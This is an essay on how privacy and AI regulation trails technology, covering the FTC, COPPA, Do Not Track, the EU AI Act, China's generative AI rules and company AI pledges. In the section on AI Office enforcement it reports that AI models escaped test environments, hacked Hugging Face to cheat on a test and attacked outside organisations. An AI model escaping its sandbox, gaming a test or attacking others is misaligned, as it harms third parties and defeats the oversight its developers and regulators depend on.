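In 1998, the year Congress stopped Brooksley Born from writing rules on swaps, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also letting websites regulate themselves, but it sent its staff to check how many did. The FTC, which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, had been studying online privacy since 1995 and encouraging self-regulation. Less than five months after it published the staff's findings, Congress passed a law to protect children's privacy online, but at the end of 2026 it still has not passed a general privacy law.

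### Four practices and a count of websites

American, Canadian and European officials had been working out principles for handling personal data since 1973. The FTC reduced them to four "fair information practices":

- Notice: a site tells people what it collects and how it will use it, before collecting anything.
- Choice: people can refuse uses beyond the one they supplied the data for, such as marketing or a sale to another company.
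- Access: people can see what a site holds about them and challenge mistakes.
- Security: the site takes reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and away from anyone without permission to use it.

For two weeks in March 1998, 40 FTC employees searched more than 1,400 websites for statements about privacy. The FTC reported in June that 92% of 674 general commercial sites collected personal information, but only 14% had any statement about what they did with it, and about 2% had a full privacy policy. Of 111 popular sites, 71% had such a statement.

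Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write their own guidelines or risk having Congress do it for them, according to Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*. The threat of regulation was not yet pressing. In July, the FTC (1998) told Congress that it saw both promising industry efforts and considerable barriers, and it did not ask for a general law.

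### The children's law

Children were the exception. The FTC's staff had also looked at 212 children's sites, and 89% of them collected personal information from children. Only 23% told children to ask a parent first, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over the data. All five commissioners recommended a law in their report, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October. The act generally requires operators of sites aimed at children under 13, and operators who know a user is under 13, to notify a parent and get consent before collecting the child's information.

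Congress passed an online privacy law for children but not for adults. The pace of technology can't explain the difference, because the web was changing as fast for children as for adults. The children's law was much narrower than a general one would have been, and the FTC had already outlined it, including when a site should need consent and when notice would be enough. Few politicians wanted to defend collecting data from ten-year-olds without their parents' knowledge, and companies that mainly served adults had little to lose. Congress also put the law into a huge spending bill that had to pass, so it didn't need a separate vote.

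Congress left the details to the FTC, whose regulations took effect in April 2000. Congress also allowed a form of co-regulation, in which industry groups could write guidelines for the FTC to approve. In 2013 the FTC extended its regulations to location data, photographs and the identifiers that companies use to follow a device from site to site. It needed no new statute, although legislators in 1998 could hardly have foreseen smartphones.

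The law had costs and gaps. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* cites press reports that one lawyer estimated compliance would cost clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year, and that some small sites had stopped serving children. The FTC had wanted parents of older children to be able to remove their children's data, but Congress left teenagers out. The law also gave general sites that did not know their users' ages a reason not to ask.

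### The 2000 survey and the request for a law

In 1999 Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two similar surveys, and a majority of the commissioners decided to give self-regulation more time. The FTC's own staff counted again in early 2000. These are the results for both years alongside those for 1998:

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: any statement about privacy | 14% | 66% | 88% |
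| Busiest sites: any statement about privacy | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Random sample: all four practices, at least in part | – | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: all four practices, at least in part | – | 22% | 42% |

The random sample in 2000 had 335 sites, and the busiest group had 91. The top row exaggerates the progress because the 1998 sample represented all American commercial sites, while the later samples included only sites with many visitors. The second row is a fairer comparison and still shows a clear improvement.

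The content of the statements was less impressive. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) gave a site credit for any statement, even "This is a Secure Order Form". Some sites promised to share data only with consent, but obtained it through a pre-ticked box at the bottom of a form. Many reserved the right to change their policies later. Some companies had joined seal programmes, which let a site display a badge if it followed certain practices and accepted monitoring. Seals appeared on 45% of the busiest sites but 8% of the random sample. Well-known companies were keener to join, as they had been with Responsible Care.

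In May 2000 the FTC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a general privacy law. The majority reasoned that the best companies had adopted decent standards but the rest were not following. The FTC could punish a site for breaking a privacy promise but could not generally make it promise anything, so a careless company was safest promising nothing. The majority wanted a statute that required the four practices in broad, technology-neutral terms and let an agency fill in the details, as the children's law did.

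Orson Swindle, one of the two dissenters, called the report "embarrassingly flawed". He pointed out that the scoring had become stricter since 1999. On the most comparable scoring, the share of sites covering all four practices had risen to 25% of the random sample and 57% of the busiest sites, well over double the 1999 figures. He also objected that the majority had set a test self-regulation could not pass, because no voluntary scheme ever brings in every company, and that nobody had weighed the costs of a law against its benefits.

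His point about the scoring is good and suggests that the voluntary effort was improving faster than the majority acknowledged. But he also complained that the survey measured only what sites said, without checking whether they did it, and this weakens the evidence of progress at least as much as the evidence of failure.

Thomas Leary dissented only in part. In *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, he wrote that a legal duty to give clear notice would be enough in most cases. In a separate text, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he gave a reason for not leaving notice to the market. Someone who buys a bad product can lose what it cost, but nobody can take back personal information once it has spread, even if customers later leave the company that leaked it.

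### A new chairman drops the request

Congress had not acted by June 2001, when Timothy Muris became chairman of the FTC under President George W. Bush. That October, in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was too soon for a general online privacy law. Banks had just carried out a 1999 law requiring them to send customers privacy notices. Muris said "acres of trees died" to produce notices that people could barely understand. He also doubted that a law should cover data collected online and ignore the larger amount collected offline.

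He also argued for waiting because the internet's growth had slowed, which he said made it more important to know what a law would cost. A year earlier, Swindle had opposed a law because the new economy was thriving and a law might stifle it.

Perhaps most important, Muris thought the FTC could do a lot under existing laws. He wanted "more law enforcement, not more laws". He promised 50% more resources for privacy, and in 2001 the FTC brought its first four penalty cases under the children's law, though the fines it disclosed were only $30,000 to $35,000 each. *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda* (Olavsrud, 2001) reported that privacy campaigners mostly welcomed the plan. Muris also proposed a national list of people who did not want telemarketing calls, to replace the marketing industry's voluntary one. The list opened in 2003, and Americans registered about 50 million numbers within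 months. Muris was therefore willing to replace self-regulation with a binding rule when the rule was simple and he already had the power to write it.

### Do Not Track

By 2000, 57% of the sites in the FTC's random sample let other companies place cookies on visitors' computers, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. A cookie is a small file that lets a company recognise a browser when it returns, so an advertising network with cookies on thousands of sites can follow one person across all of them.

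In December 2010 the FTC called for a simple way to refuse online tracking, and browser makers soon built one. If a user switched on Do Not Track, the browser added "DNT: 1" to every request it sent to a website or advertiser. This meant that the user preferred not to be tracked, but it did not block anything, and the company receiving the request decided how to respond.

In February 2012 the White House announced that advertisers would honour the Do Not Track signal. The companies that agreed, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, delivered nearly 90% of advertising based on people's browsing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Consumers to Control Industry's Cookie Appetite* (2012). President Obama also wanted Congress to pass a privacy law, but in the meantime his officials would press companies to adopt the law's principles voluntarily. The FTC could pursue a company that broke its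 pledge, according to Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track*.

But the advertisers had not promised quite what the White House said they had. Felten (2012) compared the two statements in an email the next day, *White House event*. The White House said that companies were committing to use Do Not Track. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's self-regulatory body, said it would add browser signals to the ways people could state their preferences under its own principles. Those principles restricted targeted advertising but still allowed companies to collect browsing data for purposes such as market research, though a user who switched on the setting might reasonably have expected the collection to stop.

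The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, tried to get advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups to agree on what the Do Not Track signal required. Microsoft made this harder in 2012 by switching the signal on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. Advertisers refused to honour a signal sent by default, saying that it was not the user's choice. They also stood to lose far more revenue if the signal covered most users of a major browser than if it covered only the few who changed a setting. The advertising alliance left the talks in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014.

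The W3C closed the group in January 2019. The final document, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), specifies how to send the signal but not what a company must do when it receives one. Wendy Seltzer of the W3C, in a message quoted by Fielding, said the group closed because too few sites were willing to take part and browser makers had stopped working on the system.

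Global Privacy Control, a signal very similar to Do Not Track, launched in 2020 and has done better with a law behind it. It tells a site not to sell or share the user's data. California requires companies to obey it, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included its failure to do so. About a dozen states now have such a requirement. These state laws gave the signal an agreed meaning and a penalty for ignoring it. Do Not Track had lacked both, and they were harder to secure than the technology.

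### Twenty-three state laws and no federal one

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018 (JD Supra, *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States*). Vermont became the 23rd state with one in June 2026 (LaCasse, *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*). The number of laws is a poor guide to their strength. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had urged Vermont's legislators to reject the bill, saying it resembled weak laws elsewhere (EPIC, *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill*, 2026).

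A House committee approved a bipartisan privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Another attempt failed in 2024. Some of these efforts failed because members from California and other states would not let Congress override their states' laws, according to a lawyer quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). This obstacle did not exist in 2000, when no state had a comprehensive privacy law. Delay has made a federal law harder to pass, because each new state law gives more members of Congress something to defend.

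House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act, which would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and would override state laws on the same subjects. At a hearing in June, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that companies could keep collecting whatever data they liked as long as they disclosed it in a policy that few people read. Muris had complained about unreadable notices 25 years earlier. Cliff Bentz, a Republican member, admitted to scrolling past privacy policies and clicking "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

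The bill had no realistic chance of passing in 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) lists federal privacy legislation among their possible priorities for 2027.

Governments have again acted faster to protect children. Australia has required large social media platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025, and several American states have adopted rules on checking users' ages. In September 2026 a House subcommittee dropped a proposed ban on children's use of social media and advanced a bill requiring parental consent instead, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

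### Growth, costs and what became harder to change

The European Union, by contrast, has had binding data protection rules since a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide sales.

Defenders of the American approach point out that the largest internet companies grew up in the United States. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that light privacy rules were one reason, along with protection from liability for what users post. American companies also had more venture capital and a huge home market with one main language, so it is hard to say how much light privacy rules contributed. The FTC's majority was too pessimistic about going without a general privacy law. It cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost online shops up to $18 billion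 in sales by 2002, but Americans went on to buy far more online.

There is better evidence that the GDPR did economic harm. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that about a third left after the regulation took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have been abandoned or handled data poorly, but the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. Other economists found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and that Google's share of the remaining business grew, so a strict law can help the companies its supporters worry about most.

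Waiting also made the industry harder to regulate, which is the problem Collingridge described. American internet advertising brought in $1.9 billion in 1998 and about $259 billion in 2024. In 2015 the researcher Timothy Libert examined nearly a million popular websites and found that 78% of them sent information about their visitors to Google. When Apple began requiring iPhone apps in 2021 to ask permission before tracking people, Meta, which owns Facebook, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. That is more than five times what the whole American industry earned from advertising in 1998, so a rule on choice would have threatened much less income then.

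An American law in 2000 might not have prevented this. The same advertising business grew in Europe under the 1995 directive, which national authorities enforced weakly. Even under the GDPR, Ireland's regulator did not fine Meta for lacking a valid legal basis for personalised advertising until January 2023, although the complaints had been filed on the day the regulation took effect. The FTC's proposal would at least have given an agency, probably the FTC itself, the power to update the rules before so much money depended on tracking.

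Even a company that wants to change the system can now find it difficult. In 2020 Google said it would remove other companies' cookies from its Chrome browser within two years. Advertisers and publishers objected that they relied on the cookies, and Britain's competition authority worried that removing them would strengthen Google's own advertising business. Google repeatedly postponed the change, and in 2025 it decided to keep the cookies.

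## The EU AI Act and China's generative AI rules

The European Union had binding data protection rules 23 years before any American state passed a comprehensive privacy law, and it also tried to regulate AI early. The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but some of its main rules still do not apply at the end of 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later.

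### A draft written before ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. This approach suits single-purpose software, because a company that sells a program for ranking CVs knows what its customers will do with it. But the developer of a large language model does not know how it will be used, since the same model can rank CVs, write malware or help with homework.

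The Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, the category that covers models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) treats the omission as evidence that European legislators cannot keep up with the technology. The national governments agreed their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left the Commission to work out rules for general-purpose AI later. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of the large models that other companies build on.

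In November 2023, with negotiations on the AI Act nearly over, France, Germany and Italy proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation for foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people use AI rather than from the technology itself, and their case depended little on how fast AI was developing. France and Germany also had national developers to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

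The three governments got part of what they wanted in the deal of 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers have further duties if their model poses what the act calls systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The deal kept codes of practice from the governments' plan but backed them with a law and fines.

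ChatGPT accounts for only some of the 39 months between proposal and entry into force. The governments had already spent nineteen months on their position when ChatGPT appeared, and legal checks, translation and final votes took almost eight months after the deal. Negotiators produced the rules on general-purpose models within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The slowness helped in one respect, because an act finished in 2022 would have included nothing about the most important AI models.

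### What applies in December 2026

The act's duties take effect in stages, and the EU has since moved some of the dates. The table draws on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), and the European Office of Cyprus's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

| Rule | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
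|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | February 2025 | Applies |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Applies |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Applies to newer models; August 2027 for models already on sale in August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Applies |
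| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | August 2026 | Applies; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original act | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

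The postponements came in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of technical standards, which would set out how companies can prove that they comply. Europe's private standards bodies, whose committees rely heavily on experts from industry, had missed their deadline for writing them.

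Legislators replaced that condition with fixed dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026) attributes the retreat to sustained lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from Washington. European officials said they wanted to spare smaller European firms the cost of compliance. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. The EU took eight months to postpone a large part of the act, which had taken 39 months to pass.

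The omnibus also shows that the EU can add a rule quickly. In late 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced many sexualised fake images of women and girls. The omnibus banned tools that make such images, and the ban took effect about a year later. Like the American law on children's privacy, the ban was narrow, and few politicians wanted to argue against it.

### The Code of Practice

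The act's duties on general-purpose models are brief. They include assessing and reducing systemic risks, but the act does not specify which tests to run, so it provides for a code of practice to fill in the details. *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Thirteen of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work from autumn 2024. About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts, and the developers also had separate meetings with the experts.

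The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is co-regulation, since companies helped shape the text and the Commission approved it and enforces the act behind it. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few that build the most advanced ones. A developer that signs the third chapter must write a safety framework setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It must also evaluate its models against that framework and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

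Much of this was familiar to the companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the code, American state laws and the companies' own earlier pledges share a core of safety frameworks, risk assessment, risk reduction and publication. The European rules cover more models and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

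The experts finished the code of practice in July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). The first 26 signatories (Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

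The European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code of practice, which gives them more certainty and less paperwork. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way (European Commission's *General FAQ*). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

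The American investment banks that volunteered for SEC supervision in 2004 had a similar bargain, but they could withdraw from it, whereas a developer that abandons the code must still obey the act. Meta's refusal to sign therefore weakened the Commission's oversight much less than a bank's withdrawal would have weakened the SEC's.

Drafting the code of practice gave companies another chance to influence the rules after the legislators had finished. In March 2025 seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The final code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and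 harmful manipulation. It is less firm about risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which it asks signatories to consider when they look for further dangers.

### A year of duties without penalties

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers of new general-purpose models had legal duties, but the Commission could not enforce them. The Commission had also set up the AI Pact, under which companies could promise to follow parts of the act early. In March 2026 an AI Office official said, without giving a count, that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Most of the largest developers had signed the code by then, so the complaint suggests that neither a promise nor a duty without a penalty was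 enough to make them share information readily.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

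By then the office had a serious case to deal with. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic said that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the act, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

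Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not yet fined either company.

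The Commission may have trouble making a case, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. The exemption makes sense if a model under test stays in the laboratory, which legislators could reasonably assume in 2023. The exemption illustrates the pacing problem better than the missing rules on chatbots do. Negotiators could fix the missing rules by adding a chapter to the draft, but closing a gap in a finished law takes another law or a court willing to read the exemption narrowly.

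The AI Office also has a staffing problem. Stan reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when its powers began, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone working on AI safety. Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, the AI Office has the right to see models, but it has only about a third as many specialists. The most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, as Responsible Care did in its early years, so in November several campaign groups and researchers asked EU leaders to hire enough experts to verify what developers report.

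National governments, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are further behind. Gao notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the point of contact for their regulators.

### The arithmetic of lag

People who say that AI advances faster than the law often cite METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days between 2019 and 2025, every 130.8 days among models released since 2023, and every 88.6 days among those released since 2024.

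If a capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in that time. The AI Act took 39 months, or about 1,187 days, from proposal to entry into force. At METR's rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, that is 6.04 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 66. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other rates, for a hypothetical rate of one doubling a year, and for two sets of rules that were made faster.

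| Doubling time | AI Act (39 months) | AI Omnibus (8 months) | China's 2023 measures (4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 10,800 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 130.8 days | 540 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 196.5 days | 66 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 9.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The factor of 66 fits the act's history best, because METR calculated the rate behind it over a period that includes the negotiations. The factor of 10,800 uses METR's latest doubling time, so it applies to a law that starts now and takes as long as the AI Act, if the recent trend continues throughout.

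METR's confidence interval for the middle rate runs from 107 to 161 days, and over 39 months that difference moves the factor from about 2,200 down to 170. METR has also had difficulty keeping up. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. In October 2026 the latest update logged on that page was still from May (Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*).

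Many of the AI Act's rules do not depend on how capable a model is, so the Act was not 66 times out of date on the day it took effect. The ban on emotion recognition at work applies equally to crude and advanced systems, and a duty to assess a model's risks automatically requires more as the model becomes more dangerous. METR also measures well-defined software tasks with clear answers, and it has found that AI does worse on messier work. Its figures have little bearing on whether the rules for hiring software are still sensible.

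The size of a technical change also doesn't determine whether a rule will fail. In 2022 the EU was unprepared for a new kind of product, and the act would have needed a new chapter whether time horizons had grown sixfold or sixtyfold. A fixed number in a statute, such as 10²⁵ operations, can go out of date much more easily, so the act lets the Commission change that threshold without a new law.

The 39 months are also a poor measure of regulatory lag. Legislators can revise a draft until they agree on it, so the rules' age should be counted from the deal in December 2023. The rules were not yet enforceable when they entered into force. The Commission could not penalise the developer of a model like ChatGPT's until 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

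Voluntary promises also fall behind this growth. A company that wrote a safety policy in April 2021 and didn't update it until August 2024 would have faced the same 66-fold increase. Companies can revise a policy in an afternoon, but they can weaken it just as fast. The growth is a good argument for rules that are easy to update, but not for whether a company or a regulator should update them.

### China's four months

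The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It took comments until 10 May, approved a revised text on 23 May and published it in July with the agreement of six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August.

The CAC could move this fast because agency rules do not need a vote in China's legislature. It also kept the subject narrow. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and leave out most of the subjects that took the EU so long, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The CAC called the measures "interim", so it did not have to write rules that would work for decades.

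The CAC also had earlier rules to build on. In November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, it had issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, which required providers to label such content. The 2023 measures refer providers back to these rules for labelling images and video, and they reuse a register of algorithms that the CAC had set up earlier in 2022. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, presents the deep synthesis rules as a striking case of regulation becoming obsolete almost at once. Although the term "deep synthesis" never caught on, the rules were incomplete rather than obsolete, and the CAC completed them within nine months.

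The April draft was much harsher than the final text:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covered the development of products for the public | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to improve its quality |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to make them more accurate and reliable |
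| Forbidden output | Provider retrains the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider corrects the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such rule, though other laws require it for many online services |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | None of their own; penalties under other laws |

Developers could not have complied with the draft, because nobody can guarantee that everything in a language model's training data is true. Opponents of early regulation warn about this sort of mistake. A month of comments from companies and scholars was enough to get it corrected, which suggests that a regulator can avoid some bad rules without waiting years.

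The CAC kept the political rules. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Companies therefore spent hardly any time governing themselves. Baidu had been testing its chatbot with a limited group since March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, after the measures took effect and the company received official approval.

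By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. In February 2024 a national standards committee set out how to test such services. The tests include at least 2,000 questions to check a model's answers and at least 500 that it should refuse. To pass the second part, a model must refuse at least 95% of those questions. More detailed labelling rules followed in September 2025. In the first part of a 2025 enforcement campaign, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products.

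China has found general legislation much harder. The State Council, its cabinet, included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but China still had none at the end of 2025. The Chinese measures are therefore best compared with the EU's Code of Practice, which is also detailed and limited to one kind of AI. The Code took about ten months to write, compared with four for the Chinese measures and 39 for the whole AI Act.

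### What the speed cost

The CAC approved its revised text thirteen days after comments closed. It did not publish the comments or explain which ones it had accepted, and Chinese courts cannot strike such rules down. The revisions eased demands that companies could not meet but gave chatbot users no more freedom to ask about politics. The tests that a service must pass before it opens also check that it will refuse forbidden subjects, so the procedure is a form of censorship before publication, even if Western regulators might envy its speed.

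Some of China's speed came from the lack of opposition. In the EU, seven members of the European Parliament wrote in protest over the Code of Practice, and France, Germany and Italy nearly held up the AI Act. Chinese legislators could not write to the CAC in protest, and no group of provinces could hold up the measures.

But agencies can revise rules often and still give the public notice of changes, as the American NIH did with its recombinant DNA guidelines in the early 1980s. In 2023, Verfassungsblog recommended a similar approach for AI, giving the Commission wide powers to update the list of high-risk uses. It acknowledged that this would take decisions away from elected politicians, though either the Parliament or the national governments could block an update before it took effect.

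## The company pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies made non-binding promises at the White House to develop AI responsibly, less than four weeks before China's rules on generative AI took effect. Ten months later, sixteen companies from six countries made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul, but these had no legal force either.

### Eight promises at the White House

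The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information on managing risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
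- help outsiders find and report flaws;
- develop ways to tell users when AI has made something, such as watermarks;
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges came less than three months after President Biden met the heads of four of these companies in May, and they needed no vote in Congress. Officials presented them as a first step while drafting an executive order, and said they would also pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress has not passed such legislation. The companies agreed to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden signed the order in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the pledges have outlasted it,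 at least formally.

AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. In several of the pledges, the companies also promised effort but not a result. A company that promises to "invest" in cybersecurity keeps its word by spending money, even if thieves can still copy its models. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same weakness.

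The July text applied only to models more powerful than those already available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it exempted everything the companies were already selling. Eight more companies signed in September, and officials changed the threshold to the signer's own most powerful model. Apple joined in July 2024.

### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signers on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight promises. The three indicators for the promise on testing, for example, were whether a company tested its own models, whether outsiders also tested them, and whether the tests covered every kind of risk in the pledge.

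Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, partly because the pledges were so vague. The whole team settled those scores.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Results on individual indicators varied even more:

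| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Its tests cover every kind of risk in the pledge | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
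| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

The indicators at the top of the table are easy to meet or help to sell the product. Describing what a model can do is close to advertising, and every company earned the point for joining a forum by becoming a member of a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Most of the indicators near the bottom require a company to let officials see its models or to give its own staff the power to constrain it. Responsible Care's members likewise seem to have done better where safety saved them money.

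The companies scored highest on watermarking and similar labels, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and mostly got full marks automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any promise. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not fit its own counts. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34%.

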